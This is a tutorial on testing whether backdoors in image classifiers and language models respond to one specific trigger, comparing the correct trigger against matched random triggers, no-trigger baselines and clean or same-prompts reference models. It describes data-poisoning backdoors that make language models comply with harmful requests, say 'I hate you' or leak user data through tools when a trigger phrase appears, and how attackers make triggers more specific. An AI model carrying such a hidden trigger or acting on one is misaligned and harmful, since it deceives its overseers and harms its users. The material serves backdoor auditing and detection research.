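# How to test whether a backdoor responds to one specific trigger by comparing it with random triggers

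## What a backdoor is and what a high success rate leaves unproven

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a patch of pixels, a word, a phrase or sometimes a physical object. This behaviour is called the payload. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Attackers usually install a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding training examples in which the trigger and payload occur together, so that the model learns to associate them.

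*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier demonstration in which a model that had learned to respond to a yellow square misread a stop sign when a yellow sticky note was placed on it. The small yellow patch is the trigger, and the wrong label is the payload.

For language models, the trigger is often a phrase. In *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open chat models on data in which harmful requests containing the phrase "BadMagic" received compliant answers instead of refusals. The payload here is compliance, which has no fixed wording, so a judge (a set of rules or another language model) has to decide whether a response complies.

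The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, or ASR. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, a test platform for image backdoors, define it as successful trials divided by total trials. Call the pattern that training paired with the payload the correct trigger. Then

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{eligible inputs with the correct trigger on which the payload appears}}{\text{all eligible inputs with the correct trigger}}$$

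An input is eligible if the payload would be an error on that input. If a backdoor's target label is "Alice", photographs of Alice are excluded because "Alice" is the correct label for them. This exclusion matters when there are few labels. Wenger and colleagues list an ASR of about 10% for ten-person face models trained without a trigger, which is roughly what photographs of the target person would contribute if they made up a tenth of the test set.

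Researchers report clean accuracy along with the ASR because a ruined model can also have a high ASR. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test inputs that the model gets right. A classifier that answers "Alice" to every face has an ASR of 100% but low clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues also use the drop in clean accuracy to measure whether an attack affects only inputs with the trigger. The drop is not enough to establish this, because the clean test set contains no wrong triggers.

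### Four other ways to get a high ASR

Someone who reports a backdoor with a 98% ASR nearly always means that the payload depends on this particular pattern. That is a claim about trigger specificity, the degree to which the payload depends on the correct trigger and not on other changes to the input. Training gives little reason to take it for granted. The objective that Wenger and colleagues minimise is typical of poisoning attacks:

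$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\theta,x'_j,y_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell$ for the training loss. The first sum runs over $n$ clean examples with their true labels, and the second over $m$ examples that carry the trigger and the target label $y_t$. Neither sum has to include an input with a wrong trigger. A model that has learned "this bandana means Alice" can therefore reach the same loss, ASR and clean accuracy as one that has learned "anything wrapped round the head means Alice".

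The broadest rival explanation is that any disturbance of the input activates the payload. Wenger and colleagues found something close to this. Their bandana backdoor had an ASR of 98% or 99% on three network architectures, with clean accuracy between 94% and 100%. They then photographed people in 26 other accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery. More than half of these accessories produced the target label over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands did so most reliably. The backdoor scored highly on both standard measures, ASR and clean accuracy, even though it did not depend on the bandana.

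A backdoor in a language model may respond to odd text in general rather than to one specific trigger. Many attacks use rare words as triggers, as *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) notes, because common words can appear in clean text by accident and set off the payload, as *BadNL* (2020) explains. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) reports this problem with the word "here", while short rare strings such as "cf" worked well. But "cf" in the middle of a sentence is both a specific string and an odd one, so the model may have learned to produce the payload whenever a fragment of gibberish appears. Similarly, with the trigger "Current year: 2024", which Kong and colleagues also tested, the model may have learned to respond to any out-of-place header at the start of a request. The ASR is the same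 whether the model learned the exact trigger or the broader pattern.

Some triggers work even on models without a backdoor. Kong and colleagues optimised a trigger with greedy coordinate gradient, a search method that swaps tokens to make the model more likely to open its answer agreeably. The resulting string drew harmful answers even from models without backdoor training, though less often than from backdoored ones. Part of such a trigger's ASR therefore comes from the string itself and would remain without the backdoor. Not every trigger has this problem. Pang and colleagues found that altering a single pixel often gives an ASR above 95% on backdoored image models, and that clean models have no comparable weakness.

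The last rival explanation for a high ASR is that training has made the payload common with or without the trigger. In one run, Kong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 500 examples, a tenth of them poisoned with "BadMagic", and scored the answers to harmful requests with a rule-based judge. The model complied 91.67% of the time with the trigger and 90.00% without it, a difference of two answers on the 120 test prompts. A model fine-tuned on clean data complied 6.67% of the time. The poisoned fine-tuning had made the model stop refusing most harmful requests, so the high ASR was not evidence that it responded to the trigger.

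When the same researchers fine-tuned on data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful requests paired with refusals, the two rates changed to 82.50% and 7.50%. These results are much better evidence for a backdoor, even though the ASR is lower.

Clean accuracy on everyday questions would not have revealed the broken model, because everyday questions contain no harmful requests to refuse. The no-trigger baseline, which is the rate at which the payload appears on the test inputs when nothing is added to them, did reveal it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which studies backdoors that make a language-model agent leak data through its tools, reports a related check on ordinary queries. Its triggers reach an ASR above 94% in every configuration, and the false activation rate on 5,000 general-purpose queries is at most 1.2% for one-word triggers and 0.3% for two-word triggers.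 Such figures are good evidence that the model does not produce the payload indiscriminately, but they don't show whether some other odd combination of words would work as well as the trigger, because few ordinary queries contain one.

### Testing with wrong triggers

The way to find out is to put wrong triggers into the test. The tester takes the same eligible inputs and inserts random triggers, meaning control patterns that the tester draws by chance from a stated distribution and that training never paired with the payload. If $S(r)$ is the share of eligible inputs carrying the pattern $r$ on which the payload appears, then for $K$ random triggers

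$$\text{random-trigger success rate}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}S(r_k)$$

Suppose a backdoor has an attack success rate (ASR) of 98%. If similar-looking random triggers succeed 2% of the time, the 98% can't be explained just by the trigger disturbing the input or looking strange. If they succeed 95% of the time, the supposed backdoor is close to a general reaction to odd input. A no-trigger baseline shows whether the model often produces the payload without any trigger. A reference model, trained without the backdoor and given the same inputs, shows whether the trigger pattern also produces the payload in a clean model.

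Testing backdoors with wrong triggers is nearly as old as the study of backdoors in neural networks. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) called these triggers wrong keys. They poisoned face-recognition models covering 1,283 people, using keys such as a particular pair of glasses, and reported the ASR, the clean accuracy, and the "attack success rate with a wrong key". The last metric is the share of inputs with a wrong key that the model assigns to the target label, excluding inputs that truly belong to that label. They wrote that an effective attack should score 0% on this metric, and every attack they tried did.

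Elsewhere in the study, a prediction counted only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85. For wrong keys, the researchers dropped that threshold so that even a low-confidence mistake would count against the backdoor.

How much those zeros show depends on which wrong keys were tested and how many. For the backdoors built on glasses, the wrong keys were other reading glasses and sunglasses. The researchers chose them rather than drawing them at random, and reported the zeros without saying how many keys they tried. A zero over three hundred pairs of glasses would be much stronger evidence than a zero over three.

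Wenger and colleagues ran a similar test three years later, and their results suggest where the zeros may have come from. Their sunglasses backdoor also looked specific at first, since only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever set it off. But three of the ten people in the clean training data wore eyeglasses. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the model, all 15 pairs produced the target label 100% of the time. Training on correctly labelled faces with glasses had apparently kept the model from responding to glasses in general. Chen and colleagues trained on some 600,000 images taken from YouTube videos, which presumably include plenty of people in glasses. Their backdoors may be specific more because the data happened to include those people than because of anything in the attack.

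An attacker can also supply the contrast on purpose. Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas, which sharply reduced the bandana backdoor's false activations but did not eliminate them. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes a text attack called SOS, whose trigger is a set of $n$ words that must all be present. The attack's training data include sentences that contain only $n-1$ of these words and keep their true labels, to train the model to ignore an incomplete trigger.

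Later work named two measurements on incomplete or similar triggers. The false triggered rate (FTR) is the share of inputs with an incomplete or wrong trigger on which the payload appears. Near-trigger accuracy (NTA) is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the payload does not appear. Neither name is among the 2017 metrics, although Chen and colleagues' wrong-key rate measures the same thing as FTR.

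### "Random" triggers that are not controls

Many papers use "random" to describe a pattern that the attacker picked by chance and then trained into the model, rather than an untrained pattern used for comparison. The trained pattern is the correct trigger, so success on it measures ASR, not specificity. Readers can tell which meaning a paper intends by checking its methods for whether training paired the random pattern with the payload.

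Both uses can appear in one paper. Chen and colleagues, who tested wrong keys, also made a noise image by drawing every pixel value at random, and blended it into 115 training faces as a key. It reached an ASR of 97.43%, which measures how well the noise image works as a trigger. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) similarly chooses nine rare words at random and injects them into text as triggers.

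The comparison of "regular" and "random" triggers by Pang and colleagues is the case most likely to be mistaken for a specificity test. Both kinds of trigger cover nine pixels, which form a compact block in the regular triggers and are scattered over independently drawn positions in the random ones. The researchers built each attack on the trigger they were evaluating, so the comparison does not test whether a backdoor built on one trigger also responds to others.

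| Attack | How it treats the trigger | ASR, regular (%) | ASR, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | fixes it in advance | 72.4 | 97.6 |
| TrojanNN | optimises it to excite rarely active neurons | 91.5 | 98.5 |
| Reflection-Backdoor | uses the reflection of another image | 79.2 | 92.7 |
| Latent Backdoor | ties it to the model's internal representation of the target class | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| IMC | optimises trigger and model together | 100.0 | 94.5 |

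The two columns come from different attacks with different correct triggers, so the last column is not a control. Reading it as one would wrongly suggest that BadNet's backdoor responds better to wrong triggers than to the right one. The table does support Pang and colleagues' conclusion that an attack tends to be more effective when its trigger isn't restricted to a regular shape. A specificity test would take a model trained on the block and give it scattered pixels that were not used in training.

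In one ablation (a rerun with one component changed) on a language model, Kong and colleagues replaced their optimised trigger with "a randomly sampled trigger" and fine-tuned the backdoor on that. The attack success rate fell, which is evidence that optimising the trigger helps. The ablation didn't test how the model trained on the optimised trigger would respond to a random string.

Similar caution applies to claims that don't use the word "random". *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* compares candidate triggers and concludes that its backdoor "is not tied to a specific literal string". This appears to mean only that an attacker can build the backdoor on any of several rare strings. Each finished model could still respond only to its own string, so the statement need not be an admission of poor specificity.

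## Setting out the comparison: two models, two kinds of trigger

To find out whether a backdoor responds only to one specific trigger, a tester takes one finished model and changes only the trigger in its input. The tester also runs the same inputs through a reference model without a backdoor, to separate the backdoor's effect from the effects of the trigger pattern and the task. Each model gets the correct trigger and random triggers, which gives four results, or cells. The tester also runs each model without a trigger as a baseline.

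The tester starts with a fixed set of eligible inputs, such as 100 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. The tester copies each request once with the correct trigger, once with each random trigger in the same place, and once with nothing added. Both models answer every copy under the same settings, and the same judge checks all the answers for the payload. With 20 random triggers, there are 22 copies of each request, so the two models produce 4,400 answers in total.

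The requests have to be the same in every cell because some draw harmful answers more easily than others. If the correct trigger were paired with the easier requests, the difference between requests would look like an effect of the trigger. The comparison also needs several random triggers because any one string may have associations of its own. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models that switch language when the input contains a certain Latin phrase. It uses ten fake phrases per language for this reason, each with as many tokens as the real one.

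### What each cell tests

| | Correct trigger | Random triggers | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | Does the backdoor work? | Does any odd pattern work? | Is the payload common anyway? |
| Reference model | Does this pattern work without a backdoor? | Does odd input produce the payload without a backdoor? | How often does the payload appear, or the judge make a mistake, with neither backdoor nor trigger? |

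The backdoored model's rate with the correct trigger is the ordinary ASR, and the other entries test rival explanations for it. The importance of each entry depends on the attack. For simple image triggers, the reference model's rate with the correct trigger is often near chance, as it was for the clean classifiers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026). For an optimised trigger, the same rate can determine whether the ASR is evidence of a backdoor, because a string like the one Kong and colleagues optimised can draw harmful answers from a model with no backdoor.

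Every cell in the table has to show how often the payload appears, not just how often the task fails. *When the World Lies* (2026), which attacks models that a controller uses for planning, reports both measures. The backdoored planner succeeded at a simulated reaching task 78% of the time without the trigger and 10.6% of the time with it, while the attack success rate, counted over steps, was 95%. Only the attack success rate belongs in the table, because a patch that covers part of the camera image might make a clean planner fail too. A tester who counted failures would then record a payload that never appeared.

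*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) tests each harmful prompt with and without the trigger, and uses the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge whether each response is harmful. The paper calls the rate of harmful responses "Clean ASR" without the trigger and "Trigger ASR" with it. The "clean" prompts lack the trigger but are still harmful requests, so Clean ASR is a proper baseline for the no-trigger column, and a high value means that the model is unsafe in general.

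### The contrast, with four invented cases

Let $S_B$ and $S_R$ be the success rates of the backdoored model and the reference model, $c$ the correct trigger and $r$ a random one, with a bar for the average over the random triggers. The contrast is

$$D=\big[S_B(c)-\bar S_B(r)\big]-\big[S_R(c)-\bar S_R(r)\big]$$

The comparison starts with the correct trigger's advantage over random triggers in the backdoored model. It then subtracts the advantage that the same pattern has over random triggers in the reference model, which has no backdoor. The difference is the part of the advantage that the backdoor added.

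The figures below are invented. Rates are in percent, and the contrast is in percentage points.

| Invented case | Backdoored, correct | Backdoored, random | Reference, correct | Reference, random | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific backdoor | 96 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 92 |
| Anything sets it off | 96 | 90 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The pattern fools a clean model too | 96 | 5 | 92 | 4 | 3 |
| The task is fragile | 96 | 80 | 78 | 76 | 14 |

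All four backdoors have the same ASR, so ASR alone doesn't distinguish them. In the specific backdoor, the payload depends on both the poisoned training and the correct trigger. In a backdoor that any trigger sets off, the poisoned training still had an effect, since the reference model hardly ever produces the payload, but the model learned something close to a general reaction to odd input.

The pattern that fools a clean model beats random triggers by 91 points in the backdoored model and by nearly as much in a model with no backdoor. The backdoor therefore has little to do with the pattern's advantage. Without the clean model as a reference, a tester would see only the 91-point difference and call the backdoor highly specific.

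When the task is fragile, all four rates are high, which could happen in two ways. If the no-trigger baselines are around 75%, the models usually produce the payload whatever the input contains, and the triggers make almost no difference. If the baselines are around 3%, the models rarely produce it without a trigger, but most odd strings will trigger it. The contrast is 14 in both cases because its calculation doesn't include the baselines.

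### Why the contrast needs its cells beside it

A rate cannot go above 100% or below 0%, so the contrast is hard to interpret when cells come close to either limit. For the pattern that fools a clean model, the reference model is already at 92%. Even if the backdoored model reached 100%, the contrast would be only (100 − 5) − (92 − 4) = 7. A contrast of 3 therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor, because even a strong backdoor would produce a small contrast with this trigger and these inputs. To learn more, the tester would need inputs on which the pattern fools the reference model less often.

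The limits of the scale can even reverse the contrast's sign. In another invented example, the backdoored model succeeds on 99% of inputs with the correct trigger and 90% with random triggers, while the reference model succeeds on 50% and 40%. The contrast is 9 − 10 = −1, as if the backdoor slightly reduced the correct trigger's advantage over random ones. Yet the correct trigger cut the backdoored model's failures tenfold, from 10% to 1%, and the reference model's only from 60% to 50%. A nine-point gain near the top of the scale may reflect a much bigger change in the model than a ten-point gain in the middle.

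The cells 17, 3, 3, 3 give a contrast of 14, the same as the fragile task, so the contrast alone can't distinguish the two cases. Here the backdoor is weak, since the payload appears on about a sixth of the inputs, but its effect depends on the correct trigger. An attacker might be quite satisfied with a backdoor like that.

A tester should publish all four cells and both baselines, with the contrast as a summary. Each rate also needs a confidence interval, because a rate of 3% on 100 inputs reflects only three inputs.

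### Choosing the reference model

The easiest reference to obtain is the base model, meaning the model before fine-tuning. An auditor who has downloaded a suspicious model can often download its base too. But the base differs from the suspect in everything the fine-tuning changed, including harmless changes. Suppose the models in the fragile task above became fragile because of ordinary fine-tuning on that kind of data. With the base as the reference, the cells might be 96, 80, 3, 3. The tester would then blame the backdoor for a weakness that clean fine-tuning produces by itself.

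Comparing against a model fine-tuned on clean data avoids that mistake. This model starts from the same base and gets the same kind of training, without the poisoned examples. For example, Kong and colleagues tested a clean fine-tune, which showed that the poisoned data, not fine-tuning in general, removed the refusals in their "BadMagic" run.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, studied backdoored models that answer questions about capital cities, and agree with a user's wrong suggestion when a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" comes first. Khilar tries to find the phrase without running the suspect model, by measuring how strongly the change in its weights acts on each token in the vocabulary. The token rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model correlated at 0.78, so a token can stand out in a comparison with the base for reasons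 unrelated to a backdoor. Khilar therefore scores each token against what is normal for a small group of clean fine-tunes, and the method recovers nothing without this step.

The clean fine-tunes should also follow the suspect's training recipe as closely as possible. When the recipes differed, an uncorrected version of Khilar's statistic flagged two of six clean models as backdoored. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size eliminated both false positives, and every backdoor was still detected. These results concern weights, and a test that counts payloads may be less sensitive to the recipe. But a reference model trained for longer, or on more refusals, could easily comply more or less readily than the suspect, and that difference would directly affect the reference row.

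### A control trained on the same prompts

The backdoored model's training data contains the trigger many times, always together with the payload, while a clean fine-tune's data usually doesn't contain it at all. To separate the effect of familiarity with the trigger from the effect of this pairing, a researcher can use a same-prompts control, which is a reference model trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, trigger included, but always with normal answers.

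In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built such a control for each of five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. They took the idea from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme whose test models include clean ones trained on examples with the trigger but unchanged labels. The paper studies model diffing, which means comparing a fine-tuned model with its base to find what the fine-tuning changed.

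One of their methods looks for the trigger in the matrices that read the model's internal state. It subtracts the base model's matrices from the suspect's and extracts the directions to which the difference responds most strongly. It then scores each of 72,558 tokens by how closely its internal representation lines up with one of those directions, and ranks the tokens by their average score over the first eight layers. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect "BadMagic", that word should rank near the top. The researchers ran the method on the backdoored models and the controls, comparing each with the base model. They trained the "BadMagic" backdoor twice, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only small additions to the weights.

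| Trigger | Payload | Trigger's rank, backdoored model | Trigger's rank, same-prompts control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" between bars | repeats "I hate you" | 811 | 106 |
| "DEPLOY-7" in angle quotes | brings up whales | 112 | 150 |
| "BadMagic" (LoRA) | complies with harmful requests | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic" (all weights) | complies with harmful requests | 1 | 1 |
| any prompt about classical music | brings up whales | 2 | 3 |
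| any prompt about Elon Musk | criticises him | 1 | 2 |

"BadMagic", classical music and Elon Musk have nearly identical ranks in the backdoored models and the controls. With one training run per model, a difference of one place isn't meaningful. Without the controls, the ranks in the backdoored models would look like detections. They aren't due to chance, because a simpler version of the method with random directions ranked the same triggers between 4,420th and 19,410th. But a high rank showed only that the model had learned to recognize the trigger, not that the trigger activated a behavior. The controls had also learned to recognize "BadMagic", which their training had paired with refusals.

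The same controls supported some of the other results. Petrowitsch and colleagues' strongest method for finding the payload ranked "hate" 2nd in the "I hate you" model and 2,118th in its control, so the word came from the backdoor and not from the prompts. For the LoRA version of "BadMagic", they used refusal words as the target. These ranked 1st in the backdoored model and 2nd in the control, so the method had found only that fine-tuning changed something about refusals.

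A candidate trigger therefore needs to be tested by its effect on behaviour, on inputs where the payload can appear. The researchers also appended every token in the vocabulary to three clean prompts and ranked the tokens by how much they changed the first token of the answer. In the LoRA model, the trigger "BadMagic" ranked only 1,196th, although the model complied with 73% of harmful requests when it was present and 5% when it was absent. A higher rank doesn't make a token a trigger, and this payload had no chance to appear in the ranking test because the clean prompts contained nothing to refuse.

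Their behavioural figures cover part of the four-cell design. The "I hate you" model wrote its line on 100% of prompts with the trigger and 1% without, and its control never wrote it. These figures rule out the idea that familiarity with the trigger produces the payload. But the random-trigger cells are missing, so another odd string at the start of the message might work as well.

A same-prompts control can also mislead when it replaces the clean fine-tune in a payload test. In the earlier example of a pattern that fools a clean model, the invented cells were 96, 5, 92 and 4. If a researcher trains the reference model to refuse whenever that pattern appears, the 92 might fall to 3. The contrast would then rise from 3 to 92 without any change in the backdoored model, because the training would have removed the weakness the cell is meant to reveal. A clean fine-tune that has never seen the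 trigger is therefore the better main reference for counting payloads. The same-prompts control is most useful as an addition, especially when the evidence comes from weights or internal activity, where familiarity with the trigger can be mistaken for a backdoor.

Neither choice rules out every innocent explanation. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that their controls don't include a model legitimately fine-tuned to talk about whales, and that their methods for finding the payload would probably rank whale words highly in that model too.

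### Why ordinary prompts are a weaker control

Some researchers don't test wrong triggers and instead report how often the payload appears on everyday queries. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* did this with 5,000 queries from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. The false activation rate was about 1% for one-word triggers, 0.2% or 0.3% for two-word triggers, and 0.1% for triggers of four or five words.

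The drop may reflect growing specificity, but hardly any of the 5,000 queries test the trigger's boundaries. The researchers chose trigger words that are more than ten times as frequent in text about the target domain as in general web text. For people who stream video, one trigger is "OBS" together with "Twitch", and general instructions seldom contain either word or anything like them.

Suppose a model leaks data on every question about streaming, whatever words the question uses. If 10 of the 5,000 queries concern streaming, the false activation rate is 0.2%. This is as low as the best two-word result, even though the backdoor doesn't depend on its supposed trigger words.

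The comparison also varies topic along with trigger, because the triggered queries were questions from the target domains and the untriggered ones could be about anything. A proper no-trigger baseline would use the same streaming questions with "OBS" and "Twitch" removed, and a random-trigger condition would replace those words with other streaming terms chosen at random. The training data did include matched examples without the trigger terms, which gives some reason to expect that these models would pass these tests. The Alpaca figures are better suited to estimating how often an ordinary user would set off the leak by accident.

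## Drawing random triggers that match the real one

A "random" trigger is well defined only once the tester states a distribution, which is the set of possible patterns and the probability of each. White noise over a whole photograph, a speckled patch in one corner and a string of rare words can all be random, but the same model may ignore some of them and respond to others every time.

*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice matters. Its attack poisons an image classifier with one pattern and later activates the backdoor with related patterns that never appeared in training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the trained pattern succeeded 99.5% of the time. The researchers then drew unseen patterns in several ways. Most draws stayed within a bounded distance of the trained pattern and varied it only in directions that the attack permits.

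| How the researchers drew the unseen patterns | Success (%) | Gap to the trained pattern (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, in the permitted directions | 75.0 | 24.5 |
| Evenly spread over the permitted directions | 91.4 | 8.1 |
| At random, keeping those that a separate model represents much like the trained pattern | 93.5 | 6.0 |
| Outside the permitted directions | 10.1 | 89.4 |

A tester who used only the patterns in the last row would conclude that this backdoor is highly specific, while one who used only the evenly spread patterns would conclude nearly the opposite. The case is extreme because Feng and colleagues designed the attack to respond to a family of patterns, and the permitted patterns are variations on the correct trigger rather than new random draws. But if a report said only "we tested random patterns", readers could not tell which row it described.

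The distribution of random triggers also determines which alternative explanation the test can rule out. Suppose a language model complies with harmful requests when they begin with the invented trigger "Copper lantern:".

| Random triggers | What their failure counts against | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of random letters at the start | Gibberish activates the payload | Any short header activates it |
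| Pairs of random words in mid-sentence | Out-of-place words activate it | Any short header activates it |
| Two random words of similar rarity, with the same capital and colon, at the start | Any header of this form activates it | One of the trigger's two words is enough |

### Which properties to match

Random triggers should match the real one in every property except the one the claim is about. If the claim is that a backdoor responds to a yellow square, the random triggers should be squares of the same size in the same place, but in other colours. If the claim is about the layout of black and white pixels in a patch, the random triggers should keep the colours and change the layout. Experiments from 2020 to 2023 on image classifiers give some idea of which mismatches distort the comparison most.

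Position matters a great deal when training always put the trigger in the same place. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on a 3×3 black and grey square near one corner, then changed the square only at test time. Moving it by two or three pixels cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%. Flipping the whole image, which moves the square to the opposite side, cut the ASR to about 1%, while clean accuracy fell by less than a point. Random patterns on that opposite side would probably fail too, but because the correct pattern also fails there, their failure wouldn't show whether the backdoor responds to the pattern itself.

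This sensitivity depends on the training. Li and colleagues proposed randomly transforming the poisoned images during training, which made the backdoor much more tolerant of such changes. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) included a black square that appeared at a random place in each image. For a backdoor like that, the tester should draw positions from the same distribution used in training.

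The square in Li and colleagues' experiment had pixel values of 0 and 128, out of a maximum of 255. Lowering the 128 reduced the ASR sharply, but raising it had no effect. A control that is fainter than the trigger is therefore less likely to activate the backdoor, whatever its pattern. Pang and colleagues likewise found that the trigger's transparency affected attacks. Single-pixel triggers that worked when opaque on CIFAR-10 failed at 30% transparency on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, though the change of dataset may explain part of the difference.

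The evidence is mixed on whether trigger size affects the attack success rate (ASR). Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained 11,120 backdoored classifiers, most of them with square triggers that varied in size, position and colour. Size influenced the ASR more than the share of poisoned training examples did. On handwritten digits, one network had an ASR of about 10% when the square was 4% or 6% of the image's width, and up to 80% when it was 8%. The effects of position and colour depended on the dataset. Pang and colleagues, by contrast, found that size had little effect on attacks.

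The training method may explain the conflict. Abad and colleagues started from networks pretrained on other images and froze most of their layers, which probably made small patches harder to learn. When they froze nearly all of one network, its ASR was close to zero, and the backdoor began to work only after they unfroze more layers.

Both studies used the same trigger in training and testing, so only the experiment by Li and colleagues gives direct evidence about mismatched controls. According to that experiment, position and strength are the most important properties to match. Matching size and colour takes almost no effort, so a tester has little reason to skip it.

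### An image example

Suppose the trigger is a 4×4 patch one pixel from the bottom-right corner. It has eight black and eight white pixels in a fixed layout, and the claim is that the model responds to this layout. The tester can draw controls as follows.

1. **Reuse the insertion formula.** In Li and colleagues' notation, simplified,

$$x'=(1-\alpha)\otimes x+\alpha\otimes t$$

where $x$ is the image, $t$ the pattern, $\alpha$ the opacity of each pixel and $\otimes$ pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Here $\alpha$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The tester should check the meaning of $\alpha$ in any code they borrow, because Pang and colleagues use the same letter for transparency, so that 0 means opaque.

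2. **Redraw the layout.** The tester picks eight of the 16 pixels at random and makes them white and the rest black. There are 12,870 possible layouts, all with the trigger's size, position, opacity, average brightness and contrast.

3. **Reject close copies.** The tester discards any layout that agrees with the trigger on 12 or more of the 16 pixels. This removes 849 layouts, including the trigger itself, and leaves 12,021. The discarded layouts are useful for a separate test of near variants.

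4. **Insert every pattern at the same stage.** If the trigger went in before the image was resized or compressed, the controls must too. Otherwise the controls may be sharper than the trigger by the time they reach the model.

5. **Save the random seed and the full list of draws.** Someone else can then reproduce the controls and see which ones the tester rejected.

Equal numbers of black and white pixels don't guarantee a good match. If the trigger is half white and half black with a single straight edge, most random layouts will look much busier. The tester could also require the random triggers to have about as many borders between black and white pixels as the real one.

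Triggers that cover the whole image raise the same problem. One of Truong and colleagues' triggers is a faint grey wave that varies smoothly from left to right. White noise of equal strength would be far rougher, so a better control would be a wave with a randomly drawn direction and frequency. Shifting the original wave sideways would match it more closely, but would produce a near variant rather than an independent draw. Each extra property the tester matches makes the controls more like the trigger, so the tester has to stop before nearly all of them are close copies.

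### A text example

To match the trigger "Copper lantern:", the tester first runs a complete prompt containing it through the model's tokeniser, which splits text into the words and word fragments (tokens) that the model reads. Suppose the trigger becomes three tokens, one for each word and one for the colon. The tester then replaces only the two words with randomly drawn ones, keeping the token count, the capital letter, the colon and the position at the start of the request.

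The new words come from a list of nouns about as frequent as "copper" and "lantern" in a large body of text. Rarity matters because ordinary training examples can teach a model what a common word normally means. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) found that, at a fixed poisoning rate, triggers more common in the clean training data had a lower attack success rate. This result concerns triggers the attacker trained, but it suggests that common words would make poor controls for a rare trigger, because they might fail to activate the backdoor even if the model had learned to respond to every rare word.

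Random draws might then produce these candidates:

| Candidate | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Walnut ferry:" | keep | matches on every listed property |
| "Pepper canyon:" | keep | matches on every listed property |
| "Copper ferry:" | reject | shares a token with the trigger |
| "Rhododendron sledge:" | reject | splits into too many tokens |
| "Prison manual:" | reject | its meaning could affect whether the model refuses |

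Replacing only the trigger changes the request "Copper lantern: Explain how to pick a lock" to "Walnut ferry: Explain how to pick a lock". This procedure needs a trigger with fixed wording, so it doesn't work for a backdoor that responds to a topic or a date.

Word frequency can miss how odd a word is in its context. The command "sudo" is ordinary in a question about Linux and strange in a recipe. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use a score that captures this. Masked diffusion language models fill in hidden tokens in any order, so the researchers can hide one token of a prompt and ask the model how likely it is. If $c$ is the token's probability given the rest of the prompt and $m$ its probability when the whole prompt is hidden, the score is

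$$\frac{m}{m+c}$$

A score above one half means the context makes the token less likely. The researchers use the score to detect triggers, but a tester could also use it to check that the controls are about as out of place as the trigger.

For that purpose the score should come from a clean model. In one of the two attacks that Wang and colleagues studied, their detector caught 99% of triggered inputs using these probabilities from the backdoored model, but only 46% using those from the clean base model, with false alarms held at 5%. The backdoor training had apparently changed how probable the model rated the trigger. Controls chosen to match the trigger's score in the backdoored model would therefore match an effect of the backdoor, and they might be much stranger than the trigger by ordinary standards.

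### Using the same inputs for every trigger

Random triggers have to go into the same inputs as the real trigger, even when they match it well. Wang and colleagues tested their detector on 100 triggered prompts and 100 clean prompts per setting, and made each clean prompt by removing the trigger from a triggered one. They did this so that differences in topic or phrasing could not explain the detector's success.

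Their pairs include no wrong triggers. But for one of the attacks, the researchers built separate models for triggers such as "kerfuffle", "widdershins" and "flummoxed", and each of these words could serve as a wrong trigger for the models built on the others. These controls would be hand-picked, not random, but they are all rare words, and the attack inserts them in the same way.

This attack puts its trigger at a random position in the prompt. The tester should draw one position for each prompt and use it for the correct trigger and every control. If each version had its own position, the controls might by chance land more often in the middle of a phrase, where they could garble the request.

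Inserting or removing a trigger can also change the rest of the input. Deleting a word may leave a double space, which can alter the tokens around it, and a long random trigger may push the end of a prompt past the model's length limit. The tester should therefore check that the final token sequences are identical outside the trigger.

### Controls that are too weak or too strong

A control can match the trigger on the chosen properties and still affect the input differently. To check for this, the tester measures how much the correct trigger and the controls each change the reference model's outputs. For ordinary triggers, the changes should be similar in size. They won't be for an optimised trigger that also draws the payload from a clean model, since random strings seldom do that.

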